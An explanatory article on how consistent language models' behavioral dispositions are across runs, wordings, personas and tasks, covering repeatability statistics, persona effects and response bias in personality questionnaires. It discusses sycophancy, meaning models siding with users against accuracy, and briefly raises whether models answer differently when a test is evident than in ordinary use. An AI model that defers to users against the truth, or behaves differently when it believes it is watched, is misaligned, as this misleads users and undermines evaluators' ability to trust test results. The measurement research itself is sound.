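# How consistent language models' behavioral dispositions are across prompts, runs and tasks

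## What counts as a consistent behavioral disposition

A behavioral disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, which an observer infers from behavior on many occasions. People ascribe such tendencies to one another, to animals and now to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users and researchers describe one model as cautious and another as cooperative. They call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with, flatter or defer to the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. People who describe a model in these ways are predicting that it will act in much the same way in conversations nobody has tested. Anyone who tries a model on a few hundred problems and then releases it to the public relies on that prediction.

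Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) state in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that a profile based on a real trait reappears when the questions, their framing or the task change, while a profile based on something else can shift with how the test asks its questions. This condition is harder to apply than it sounds because a behavior can stay the same in several senses, and a model can be consistent in one sense but not another.

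### Why one answer or one average is not enough

At each step, a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software running the model divides these scores by a setting called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a low one favors the token with the top score. As the temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks that token.

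Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model's reply depends on a single token, with a 55 percent probability of agreeing and a 45 percent probability of correcting the user at a temperature of 1. Over a hundred runs of the same prompt, the model will agree about 55 times. At a temperature of 0.5 it will agree about 60 times, and near zero almost always. One reply is therefore not enough to distinguish a model that leans slightly toward agreeing from one that nearly always agrees. A hundred replies at temperature zero are not enough either, because they repeat the more likely answer regardless of how much more likely it is.

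Averaging over many questions removes this difficulty but not others. A model that sides with the user on half of 200 questions may be inconsistent on every question, or it may always side with the user on politics and never on arithmetic. The average is 50 percent in both cases, but a user who asks only about arithmetic would see very different behavior from the two models.

The 200 questions also share a context, which here means anything that varies between two measurements of one model. The mildest change is another sampling run. A researcher can also reword the question, or ask the model to choose between lettered options instead of answering in free text. A persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described character, changes the context further, and so does the conversation that came before. When the model works as an agent, the context also includes the harness, the software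 that gives the model tools and lets it act in steps. The task itself can also change, for example from answering quiz questions to reviewing a user's essay. A model that behaves consistently under a mild change may not do so under a larger one.

Consistent behavior alone also doesn't show that the behavior is related to the trait being measured. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, and five of them (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gemma-3-1b-it, SmolLM3-3B, Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410 and TildeOpen-30b) answered every item with the same number. They did this even for items with opposite meanings, such as worrying about things and keeping one's cool. Those answers carry no information about worry, so a test has to separate a trait from a habit of responding.

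### Four kinds of consistency

A *stable average level* is a property of a single model. For example, a model might side with the user in about 60 percent of cases in one measurement and about 60 percent in the next.

*Repeatability* is the share of the variation in a behavior that comes from differences between models rather than between measurements of the same model. Estimating it requires several models and more than one measurement of each. When repeatability is high, a new measurement of a model will probably be closer to that model's earlier results than to other models' results.

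*Rank-order stability* is the degree to which models keep the same order when the context changes. For example, three models might side with the user in 20, 50 and 80 percent of cases, and in 60, 70 and 90 percent when the user claims to be an expert. Their order is the same even though every rate has risen. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a W. W. Norton personality textbook, gives a human example. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in line at a motor vehicle office, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative person in the line.

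*Cross-task consistency* is the correlation, across models, between scores on different tasks meant to measure the same disposition. It is a stricter standard than rank-order stability under a new wording, because two tasks may share little beyond the label researchers have given them. A low correlation could therefore mean that the models are inconsistent or that the tasks measure different things.

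Real data can show one of these properties without the others, so Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested stability within a task, consistency across tasks and differences between models separately in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*.

### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance)

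The ICC is a proportion of variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues trace the idea to engineers who wanted to know how accurately a machine fills a bottle or cuts a screw. In the study of behavior, an ICC of 0 means that individuals do not differ consistently, and an ICC of 1 means that they differ and each repeats itself exactly. The ICC is also the expected correlation between two measurements of the same individual.

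In a hypothetical example, three models take a quiz in which the user disputes the correct answer, and researchers record how often each model sides with the user in three separate runs. The same models later review essays, and the researchers record how often each model endorses a user's inflated opinion of an essay.

| Model | Quiz, run 1 | Quiz, run 2 | Quiz, run 3 | Quiz average | Essay average |
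|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 40% |

On the quiz, each model's three runs have a variance of 25 squared percentage points, which is the within-model variance. The three models' averages have a variance of 900. About 8 of that 900 (25/3) is noise, because averages of three runs would vary by that much even among identical models. Subtracting it leaves a between-model variance of about 892, so the ICC is 892 / (892 + 25), or about 0.97.

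Three other models might each side with the user in 89, 90 and 91 percent of cases over three runs. They would be much steadier than A, B and C, whose results moved by five points in either direction. But all three average 90 percent, so there is no variance between the models and the ICC is zero. (The correction for noise pushes the estimated between-model variance slightly below zero, which analysts usually treat as zero.) If every run came out at exactly 90 percent, both variances would be zero and the ICC would be undefined. The ICC therefore measures consistency relative to the differences between models in the group, and a low value can mean either that each model varies a lot between runs or that the models are alike. This matters especially for safety questions, since a group of models that all side with the user 90 percent of the time has a very strong disposition but an ICC of zero.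 Nakagawa and colleagues recommend that researchers report all the variances behind an ICC, which would resolve the ambiguity.

Repeatability also depends on which sources of variance the denominator includes. Suppose that the total variance in some behavior is 100, of which 30 comes from differences between models, 30 from differences in wording and 40 from leftover noise. If researchers include the variance from wording because wording varies in real use, the repeatability is 30/100, or 0.30. If they regard it as an artifact of their design and remove it, the repeatability is 30/70, or 0.43. Nakagawa and colleagues call these the unadjusted and the adjusted repeatability. Either may be right for a given purpose, but a reader who compares an adjusted value from one study with an unadjusted value from another could mistake a difference in calculation for a difference between the models.

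The models' ranking on the quiz reverses on the essays, despite the quiz's ICC of 0.97. Model A gave way least on the quiz and most on the essays, model C did the reverse, and the correlation across models between the two sets of averages is −1. Model B scores 50 percent on both tasks, and so does the group, so a researcher who looked only at the group average would see no change. Treating the quiz and essay averages as two measurements of a single behavior lowers the repeatability from 0.97 to zero. Three models are far too few for a conclusion, since one random ordering in six would reverse the ranks exactly. The example shows only that models can be almost perfectly repeatable on one task without having a general tendency to side with users.

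Most studies count each released model as one individual. Meyer and colleagues treated their 56 models as 56 respondents, and Zhao and colleagues used 80 models as the groups in their ICC. Researchers could instead group results by developer, or treat each combination of model and harness as an individual. Successive versions from one company may resemble one another, so 80 models may amount to fewer than 80 independent cases.

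### Correlations between models and within one model

A correlation can also be calculated across models or across conditions within a single model, and the two may have opposite signs. Suppose three models apologize in an average of 10, 20 and 30 percent of their replies, and side with the user in an average of 30, 50 and 70 percent. The correlation across models is +1, so models that apologize more also side with the user more.

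We can vary the user's mood for the middle model alone. It apologizes in 15 percent of replies to a calm user, 20 percent to an irritated one and 25 percent to a furious one. It sides with the user in 55, 50 and 45 percent of replies, respectively. Within this model, the correlation between the two behaviors is −1, since it apologizes more and sides with the user less as the user gets angrier. This doesn't contradict the earlier figures, because the middle model's averages are still 20 and 50 percent.

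A buyer choosing the least deferential of several models can use the correlation between apologizing and deference across models. A developer trying to make one model less deferential by provoking fewer apologies needs the correlation within that model, and would be misled by the one across models. Behavioral ecologists routinely distinguish the two. *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations*, a study of a wild animal population, reports them separately for risk-taking, aggression and the avoidance of novelty.

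### Yardsticks from people and animals

Whether a figure is high or low depends on a comparison, and the nearest available comparisons come from humans and other animals. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that correlations between a measure of personality and behavior, or between behavior in one situation and behavior in another, seldom exceed about 0.30. W. W. Norton's chapter gives 0.40 as the most that critics of traits would allow. The correlation between a personality score and behavior measures predictive validity, which is how well the score predicts behavior that researchers measure separately.

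Mischel took the low ceiling as evidence against broad traits, an inference that is open to doubt. W. W. Norton's chapter describes a common conversion in which a correlation of 0.40 means predicting correctly about 70 percent of the time, and 0.30 means 65 percent, where guessing would succeed half the time. Situations do not obviously predict behavior better. The chapter cites a review that put the typical effect of the situation in social psychology experiments at a correlation of 0.21. A correlation of 0.30 is still a useful reference point for language models, though it describes people and mostly concerns single acts.

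Seymour Epstein found in 1979 that behavior is more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions than when they compare single acts, because the ups and downs around a person's usual level tend to cancel. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, if two single occasions correlate at *r*, an average over *k* occasions has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.30, averaging over ten occasions gives a reliability of about 0.81.

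*How Stable, Really?* describes research by Fleeson and Gallagher on daily life, in which people's behavior varied more within each person than between people, but a person's standing on a trait still generally predicted their overall level of the matching behavior. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, differences between people accounted for 31 to 55 percent of the variance in daily behaviors and 54 to 67 percent of the variance in feelings and other experiences. When the researchers averaged experiences related to neuroticism, extraversion and openness over a week, one week's averages correlated with the next week's at 0.93 or more.

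The same arithmetic applies to models A, B and C. Suppose each quiz answer is an independent draw with a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of siding with the user, depending on the model. The ICC is then about 0.32 for single answers and about 0.98 for runs of 100 questions, close to the figure in the example, although the models are the same. An ICC for a language model therefore means little without the number of answers behind each score. Averaging removes noise but not real reversals, so more quiz runs and more essays would only make it more certain that A and C switch ranks between the two tasks.

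For animals, the standard reference is the 2009 meta-analysis by Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, which pooled 759 estimates from 114 studies and found an average repeatability of 0.37. Nakagawa and colleagues still cite that average and say behavior usually ranges from near zero to roughly 0.8. Repeatability also seems to depend on the interval between measurements. When researchers tested males in a wild population for risk-taking, aggression and novelty avoidance, repeatability tended to be higher within a breeding season than between years, though the evidence was clear only for the three behaviors combined.

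A language model can easily exceed the animal figure of 0.37, but the comparison favors the model because its test conditions change less. An animal is older at its second test, hungrier or better fed, and in different weather. When a model answers the identical prompt in two separate sessions, it carries nothing over from the first, and only the random draw of tokens differs, apart from small numerical effects in the computation. The animal figure is a fairer standard when the prompt's wording, the conversation or the harness changes between measurements. It is not a standard for consistency across tasks, because it mostly concerns one behavior measured repeatedly.

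## Repeated runs, reworded prompts and changed settings

A random seed is the number that determines the software's random draws. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) varied both the seed and the prompt's wording for one set of questions, which let them compare the two effects with the differences between models.

In May and July 2026, they asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey, on subjects such as happiness, national pride and abortion. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were commercial models. The other nine were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma2-2B, Phi3-Mini, Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B, AceGPT-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model answered one version of each question under ten seeds. Each model also answered every question with 30 different versions of the instructions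 placed before the question. These versions combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of telling the model that it was an ordinary human being.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the answers across seeds, and again across wordings. For each question they also calculated the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. They combined the three figures in a noise-to-signal ratio:

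noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / spread between models

When the ratio is above 1, a single answer cannot reliably distinguish a model from the group average. This was the case for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent), and the median ratio was 0.87. The models differed greatly. The ratio never exceeded 1 for Qwen2.5-3B, but it did on nine questions out of ten for Yi-6B. Wording generally mattered more than the random seed.

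The threshold is stricter than it looks because Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately added the standard deviations of the two noise sources. The variances of independent sources add, so summing their standard deviations gives an upper bound on the total noise. If every model had a ratio of 1, the ICC for single answers would be 0.50 if all the noise came from one source and 0.67 if it came equally from both. Either figure is above the 0.37 average for animal behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratios, however, are too low, because it answered at deterministic settings, which made its spread across seeds zero.

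The ratio also counts every effect of wording as noise, including effects that all the models share. On Nguyen and Ahmad's two-dimensional map of the answers, combative instructions moved the models, on average, about half a unit in the same direction along one axis. An equal shift in all the models changes how close each one appears to be to the population of Sweden, for example, but not which model scores highest. Some shifts, however, varied widely between models. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units, which is comparable to the gaps between countries, and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.1.

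Results for a group of models can also look steady when one of the models is not. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable looked fairly reliable, with a median ratio of 0.57, partly because four models always gave the highest rating. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer in 25 of the 29 other wordings, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. Llama3.1-8B refused to answer this question and the one on abortion under all 30 wordings. Nguyen and Ahmad rightly left those refusals out of the ratio because they supply no rating, but refusing every time is also very consistent behavior.

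### Separating wording from the question

These survey answers were self-reports by models playing a human. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) scored what models do, but they measured correctness, an ability rather than a disposition. Their method still applies to any behavior that a researcher can score as yes or no, such as siding with the user.

They took standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and altered the questions without changing the right answer. Some alterations were typos or stray quotation marks, and others were paraphrases or added personas. For each model they then divided the variance in correctness into two parts:

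total variance = variance between questions' averages + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers three questions in four wordings each. It gets the first right every time, the second wrong every time, and the third right in two wordings out of four. Half of the 12 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.25. The questions' averages are 1, 0 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.167. The remaining 0.083, a third of the total, is due to wording, which affected only the third question. If the same figures measured how often a model sides with users, two thirds of the variance would come from consistent differences in which claims it accepts.

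Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 families) and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. Paraphrases by another language model lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy over six tests by at most 0.4 percentage points, while damage to individual words lowered it by 6.5. A model's robustness to paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that it can handle messy typing.

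A single alteration to the prompt changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. That figure includes even a swap between two neighboring models, which leaves the rank correlation at 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation preserved most of the order, with average rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, which most readers would hardly notice, reordered the models substantially and lowered the averages to between 0.63 and 0.67.

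### Longer conversations and simulated characters

Studies disagree about how much a model's scores change when it retakes a personality questionnaire. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave several models a standard Big Five questionnaire five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) instead reports that scores were highly volatile on retesting and strongly affected by changes in the input. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-7B came close to human stability, and in which larger versions of Google's Flan-PaLM gave more reliable scores than smaller ones. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as a repetition, since repeating a questionnaire under identical conditions is a much easier test than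 rephrasing its questions each time.

Tosato and colleagues examined question order, model size and conversation history in PERSIST, their 2025 study of instability. Conversation history varies the most of the three in ordinary use, because two users rarely ask the same question after the same exchanges.

*Stick to your Role!* (2024), an earlier study by Kovač and colleagues, applied a rank-order test to conversations. Each model played a population of fictional characters or real people, who held short simulated conversations on different topics and then completed a questionnaire about their values. The researchers correlated the characters' scores after one topic with their scores after another. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than LLaMa-2 and Phi, but every model was less stable than humans, even though the comparison favored the models. The characters'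 rank order also became less stable as conversations grew longer.

The individuals in that correlation are characters, all played by one model. A high value means that the model keeps its characters distinct, which matters to anyone who uses it to simulate a population. The correlation does not compare models with each other, so it does not show whether Mixtral remains more traditional than GPT-3.5 from one conversation to the next.

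In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and completed a clinical questionnaire in 50 independent runs. For five of the six models, the standard deviation of a score averaged only 2 to 4 percent of its mean. In a second 2026 study, researchers instead extended a single conversation with nine neutral exchanges, and the scores rose for four of the five models they tested. A character can therefore be nearly identical at the start of every conversation and still drift within each one, which repeated short tests would not detect.

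*Stable Personas* (2026) compared characters' self-reports with observers' ratings between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation. The self-reports hardly changed, rising by an average of 0.20 points for characters with strongly pronounced traits. Observers' ratings of the same characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the persona prompt. The models kept describing their characters in the same terms while displaying the traits less. The observers' ratings are more important for a study of dispositions.

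### Five models with five personas

A persona prompt changes the instructions themselves. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a model's character remains when its persona changes. They scored models by having them judge one another.

Two models answer the same prompt, usually a question from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. A third model compares the answers against a list of criteria, which Chang and colleagues call a constitution, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Only the judge sees the criteria. It also compares the answers in the opposite order, and if its preference reverses, the researchers record a tie. A statistical model turns thousands of these verdicts into a table of trust. The entry *T*<sub>ij</sub> estimates how often judge *i* would choose model *j*'s answer as the best in the group, so each judge's entries add up to 1. Model *j*'s score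 is then

*t*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub> *T*<sub>ij</sub>

Each judge's ratings count in proportion to its own score. Because the scores depend on one another, a computer starts with equal weights and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. Suppose judge A gives 0.6 of its trust to itself and 0.4 to B, while B gives 0.3 to A and 0.7 to itself. A simple average would give A 0.45 and B 0.55. The weighted scores are 0.43 and 0.57, because B's ratings count for more. The scores add up to 1, so one model's score can rise only if another's falls.

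Chang and colleagues combined each of five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) with each of five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had the 25 combinations judge one another against a constitution for kindness. Differences between the models' averages accounted for 21 percent of the variance in scores, and Chang and colleagues attributed the other 79 percent to the persona. They concluded that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

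The 79 percent includes all variation within models, not just the persona's general effect. Suppose an empathetic persona raises model A's score from 2 to 8 and lowers model B's from 8 to 2. Each model averages 5, so the formula attributes all the variance to the persona. But the average across the two models is also 5 both before and after the change, so the persona doesn't make models kinder in general. The variance comes from differences in how the models respond to the persona, which statisticians call an interaction.

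This omission makes the 21 percent hard to judge. Even in a random split of the 25 scores into five groups of five, differences between the groups' averages would account for about 17 percent of the variance on average, not far below the observed figure. But this comparison is too harsh if each persona affects all five models in much the same way, because differences between models under the same persona would then be systematic. Separating the persona's general effect from its interaction with the model would show how similar the effects are across models.

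The split also depends on which personas the researchers chose. Suppose the models account for 21 of 100 units of variance and the personas for 79. If milder personas moved every score half as far, their variance would fall to a quarter, or about 20, and the models' share would rise from 21 percent to about half, even though the models were no more consistent than before. More extreme personas would have the opposite effect. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures, and the judges rated Martin Luther King the kindest and Lenin and Nietzsche the least kind. The models' share of the variance would probably be smaller with a set of personas that included those three than with a set of helpful assistants.

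Removing the persona can also have a large effect. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, models without a persona prompt differed so much that their scores covered nearly the whole scale. A detailed persona gives every model the same target, and the more exactly it specifies the behavior, the less the models can differ. The 79 percent figure therefore applies only to these five models with these five personas, and there is no general figure for how much of a model's behavior comes from the persona.

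### Described circumstances and agent frameworks

A prompt can also change a character's circumstances without changing the character. Yu and colleagues told models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just experienced one of six life events, such as marriage or the loss of a job. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b with the Big Five questionnaire, which scores each trait out of 60. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14.

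These are large shifts from baselines that had barely changed over five runs, so a steady neutral baseline doesn't show how far a score can move. The shifts don't necessarily mean that the disposition is unstable. A model told it has just been divorced and then asked about worry and sociability may simply be following the instruction to take its situation into account.

Yu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini inside AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. In the six locations, the model's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points when it answered alone, but by nearly 20 points in several locations when it answered through AutoGen. The underlying model was the same, so tests of a model on its own may not show how it will behave when deployed in such a framework.

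### Changing the writing task

EigenBench gives a small example of how models' rankings can change with the prompts. Chang and colleagues scored five models for kindness on three sets of prompts: questions from r/AskReddit, moral dilemmas about AI, and opening messages that volunteers had written to chatbots. The table gives each model's rank, with its score in brackets on a scale like that of chess ratings.

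| Model | Reddit questions | AI dilemmas | Chatbot messages | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (1567) | 1 (1543) | 1 (1568) | 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 (1530) | 2 (1538) | 3 (1460) | 7 |
| GPT 4.1 | 3 (1478) | 5 (1433) | 5 (1403) | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 4 (1468) | 3 (1493) | 2 (1559) | 9 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 5 (1419) | 4 (1468) | 4 (1448) | 13 |

Kendall's W summarizes the agreement among several rankings. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every item ends up with the same sum of ranks. For *m* rankings of *n* models without ties,

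W = 12S / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the rank sums and their average. Here the average is 9 and S is 36 + 4 + 16 + 0 + 16 = 72, so W is 864/1,080, or 0.80. Agreement is high, mainly because Gemini always comes first.

Claude nevertheless leads Grok by 62 points on the Reddit questions but trails it by 99 on the chatbot messages. The two models' average scores differ by 18.5 points, and the two sets' averages differ by 10.5. If the effects of model and set simply added up, Claude would score about 1490 on the Reddit questions, but it scored 1530. This difference reflects the model-by-context interaction, which accounts for about 93 percent of the variance among the four scores. That share is extreme because the comparison picks out two models whose order reversed.

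In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. Nine models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, three versions of Llama and four of Qwen 3) wrote texts on 100 topics in five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script and a neutral setting. Each model wrote 500 texts per setting, and automatic classifiers scored the texts on 11 traits, the Big Five and six emotions.

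The average W over the 11 traits was 0.66, ranging from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. Five unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.20, so the rankings agreed somewhat even for fear. A W of 0.66 across five settings corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of settings. The video script's rankings differed most from the others, correlating with them at only 0.36, perhaps because it was the only task that required the model to speak in the first person.

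On average, differences between models accounted for 40 percent of the variance in the traits' average scores, differences between settings for another 40 percent, and the interaction between model and setting for 19.8 percent. The models' repeatability is therefore roughly 0.40 unadjusted and 0.67 adjusted, which excludes the effect of setting that all models share. For anger the interaction reached 41 percent, so knowing which model wrote the angriest news articles would not help much in predicting which wrote the angriest school essays.

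These differences are all very small. The classifiers' scores are probabilities, and the median distance from a reference text on the same topic was 0.3 percentage points. On the Big Five, no trait varied by more than 1.6 points across all models and settings. In 28 percent of cases, the model was statistically indistinguishable from the reference text. When models are this close together, a trivial change can move one several places in the ranking, and Trhlik and colleagues regard the result mainly as a warning that such rankings are noisy. The result is weak evidence that any model behaves very differently in a school essay than in a news article.

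Their main experiments give stronger evidence that context has an effect. While doing one of the five writing tasks, models chose between two countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, changing the writing task significantly changed the pattern of choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, or 37 percent. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, or about 5 percent, which is the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. Of the five models in this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant changes in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the least, with 15.

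The same five models also chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including sums of money, human deaths averted and gains in power by an AI system. Their overall rankings were very stable across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. No model preferred nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease in any writing task. Finer comparisons were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing the death of one person from a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

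A developer who tested only the neutral setting would have concluded that the model always puts the human life first. Trhlik and colleagues do not separate a change in the model's preference from a change in what it infers the user wants. When it writes a Reddit post, for example, it may choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose. The distinction matters for explaining the behavior, but the reader of the post gets a different answer either way.

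### Evident tests and ordinary use

The writing tasks resemble common uses of chatbots, but researchers wrote every prompt, and an essay that requires a choice between option A and option B still looks like a test. EigenBench is closer to ordinary use because its prompts include messages from real people and the models are not told that their answers will be judged. Since this is true of all its scored conversations, they cannot show whether models answer differently when a test is evident. Chang and colleagues also asked the models to rate themselves, but comparing those ratings with the scored conversations changes both the measure and the setting.

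None of these studies measures the same disposition in the same way in both an obvious test and ordinary use. Doing so would require real conversations and test prompts on matching subjects, scored by the same rules. The gap between 37 percent for writing tasks and 10 percent for paraphrases gives some reason to expect a difference between tests and ordinary use, because moving from one to the other changes the task as well as the wording.

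## Response bias that looks like a trait

Two models can appear to differ in a trait because they have different answering habits. Suppose a questionnaire measures caution with ten statements such as "I check things twice", and one model answers 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 whatever the statement is, while another always answers 2. The models appear to differ in caution, and the difference is perfectly repeatable, but each would give the same answers to ten statements about opera. A choice task has the same problem if a model tends to pick option B and option B is always the safer gamble.

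A response bias is a tendency to favor one end of a scale or one labeled option regardless of the question's content. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any assertion. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate from survey research that the effect is around 10 percent.

Repeating the test doesn't remove a response bias. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, a model's preference for one answer slot adds a fixed amount to its score if the target answer is always in the same slot. A high ICC doesn't rule out this bias either, because a fixed amount that differs from model to model counts as variance between models.

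Questionnaires for people address this with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. An anxious person will agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while a model that favors high numbers will agree with both. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) counts such contradictions, which average about 8 percent in people. Scout, one of the models in the benchmark, contradicted itself more often than people did, although it repeated its answers more consistently.

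### Separating the trait from the bias

In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues expressed this reasoning as a model in which each answer combines a trait, a bias and noise:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level and b is its bias. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and ε is noise that differs from item to item. Over many items the noise roughly averages out, which leaves two means, F for the forward items and R for the reverse items:

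F = m + (θ − m) + b = θ + b

R = m − (θ − m) + b = 2m − θ + b

The bias raises both means, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Subtracting the second equation from the first therefore eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

A model might average 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse items of a neuroticism questionnaire with a 1 to 5 scale. Half the difference is 0.2, so its trait level is 3.2, close to the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4.0, so its bias is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0 point toward agreement. A researcher who used only the forward items would score the model at 4.2 and call it highly neurotic. One who used only the reverse items would flip the scale, as is standard, score it at 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, and call it calm.

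If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the ordinary questionnaire score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. With a quarter of the items reversed, the same model would score 3.7. The bias cancels only when p is one half, so whoever chooses the items can move this model's score anywhere between 2.2 and 4.2 by changing p.

Earlier models had this problem too. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed with contradictory statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. They measured "agree bias" as F + R − 6 on a five-point scale, which is twice b. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 (b = 0.3) and 1.5 for the other two (b = 0.75). Among a million people who had taken the same test online, the average agree bias was close to zero.

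### Differences between 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied their equations to 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. They presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. Each instrument was a scale or task that measures one trait or one facet of a trait. The 300-item personality questionnaire supplied five, one for each Big Five trait, and a battery on risk preference supplied another 24. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people on the questionnaire and 1,507 on the risk battery.

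The correlation between respondents' forward and reverse means shows whether trait or bias accounts for more of the variation among respondents. If respondents differ mainly in neuroticism, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in how much they favor high numbers, the two means will rise together, and the correlation will be positive. When trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If the means also contain little noise, the bias's share of the combined variance of trait and bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation.

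For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so the bias's share was 9 percent in people and 84 percent in models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 percent in people and from 81 to 90 percent in models. The correlations still imply shares of 78 to 87 percent in models after excluding the five that gave every item the same number.

Some models were biased toward high numbers and others toward low ones. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that the bias comes from training models to please users, which should make all of them agree too much. Tests with yes-or-no answers also show no general lean toward agreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports that models lean toward "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency, while *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found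 strong preferences for "yes" in some models and for "no" in others, including current reasoning models.

A model's bias also kept much the same direction and size across instruments, more so within a questionnaire than between questionnaires and tasks. The bias is therefore a consistent tendency, but it concerns numbers and labels, so a developer can learn little from it about whether the model will take risks.

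### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

Researchers usually judge whether a questionnaire measures a single thing by its internal consistency, which is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The standard measure of internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, follows the Spearman-Brown formula, with the number of items in place of the number of occasions and the average correlation between items as *r*.

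Suppose a group of models differ only in response bias, and their answers to any two of four forward-keyed items correlate at 0.6. Alpha is then 0.86, which most researchers would accept as good evidence of a trait. Now suppose two of the four items are reverse-keyed. Once the researcher flips the scores on those two, the two same-keyed pairs still correlate at 0.6, but the four mixed pairs correlate at −0.6. The average correlation falls to −0.2, and alpha falls to −2. If a trait had produced the original correlations, all six pairs would have stayed at 0.6.

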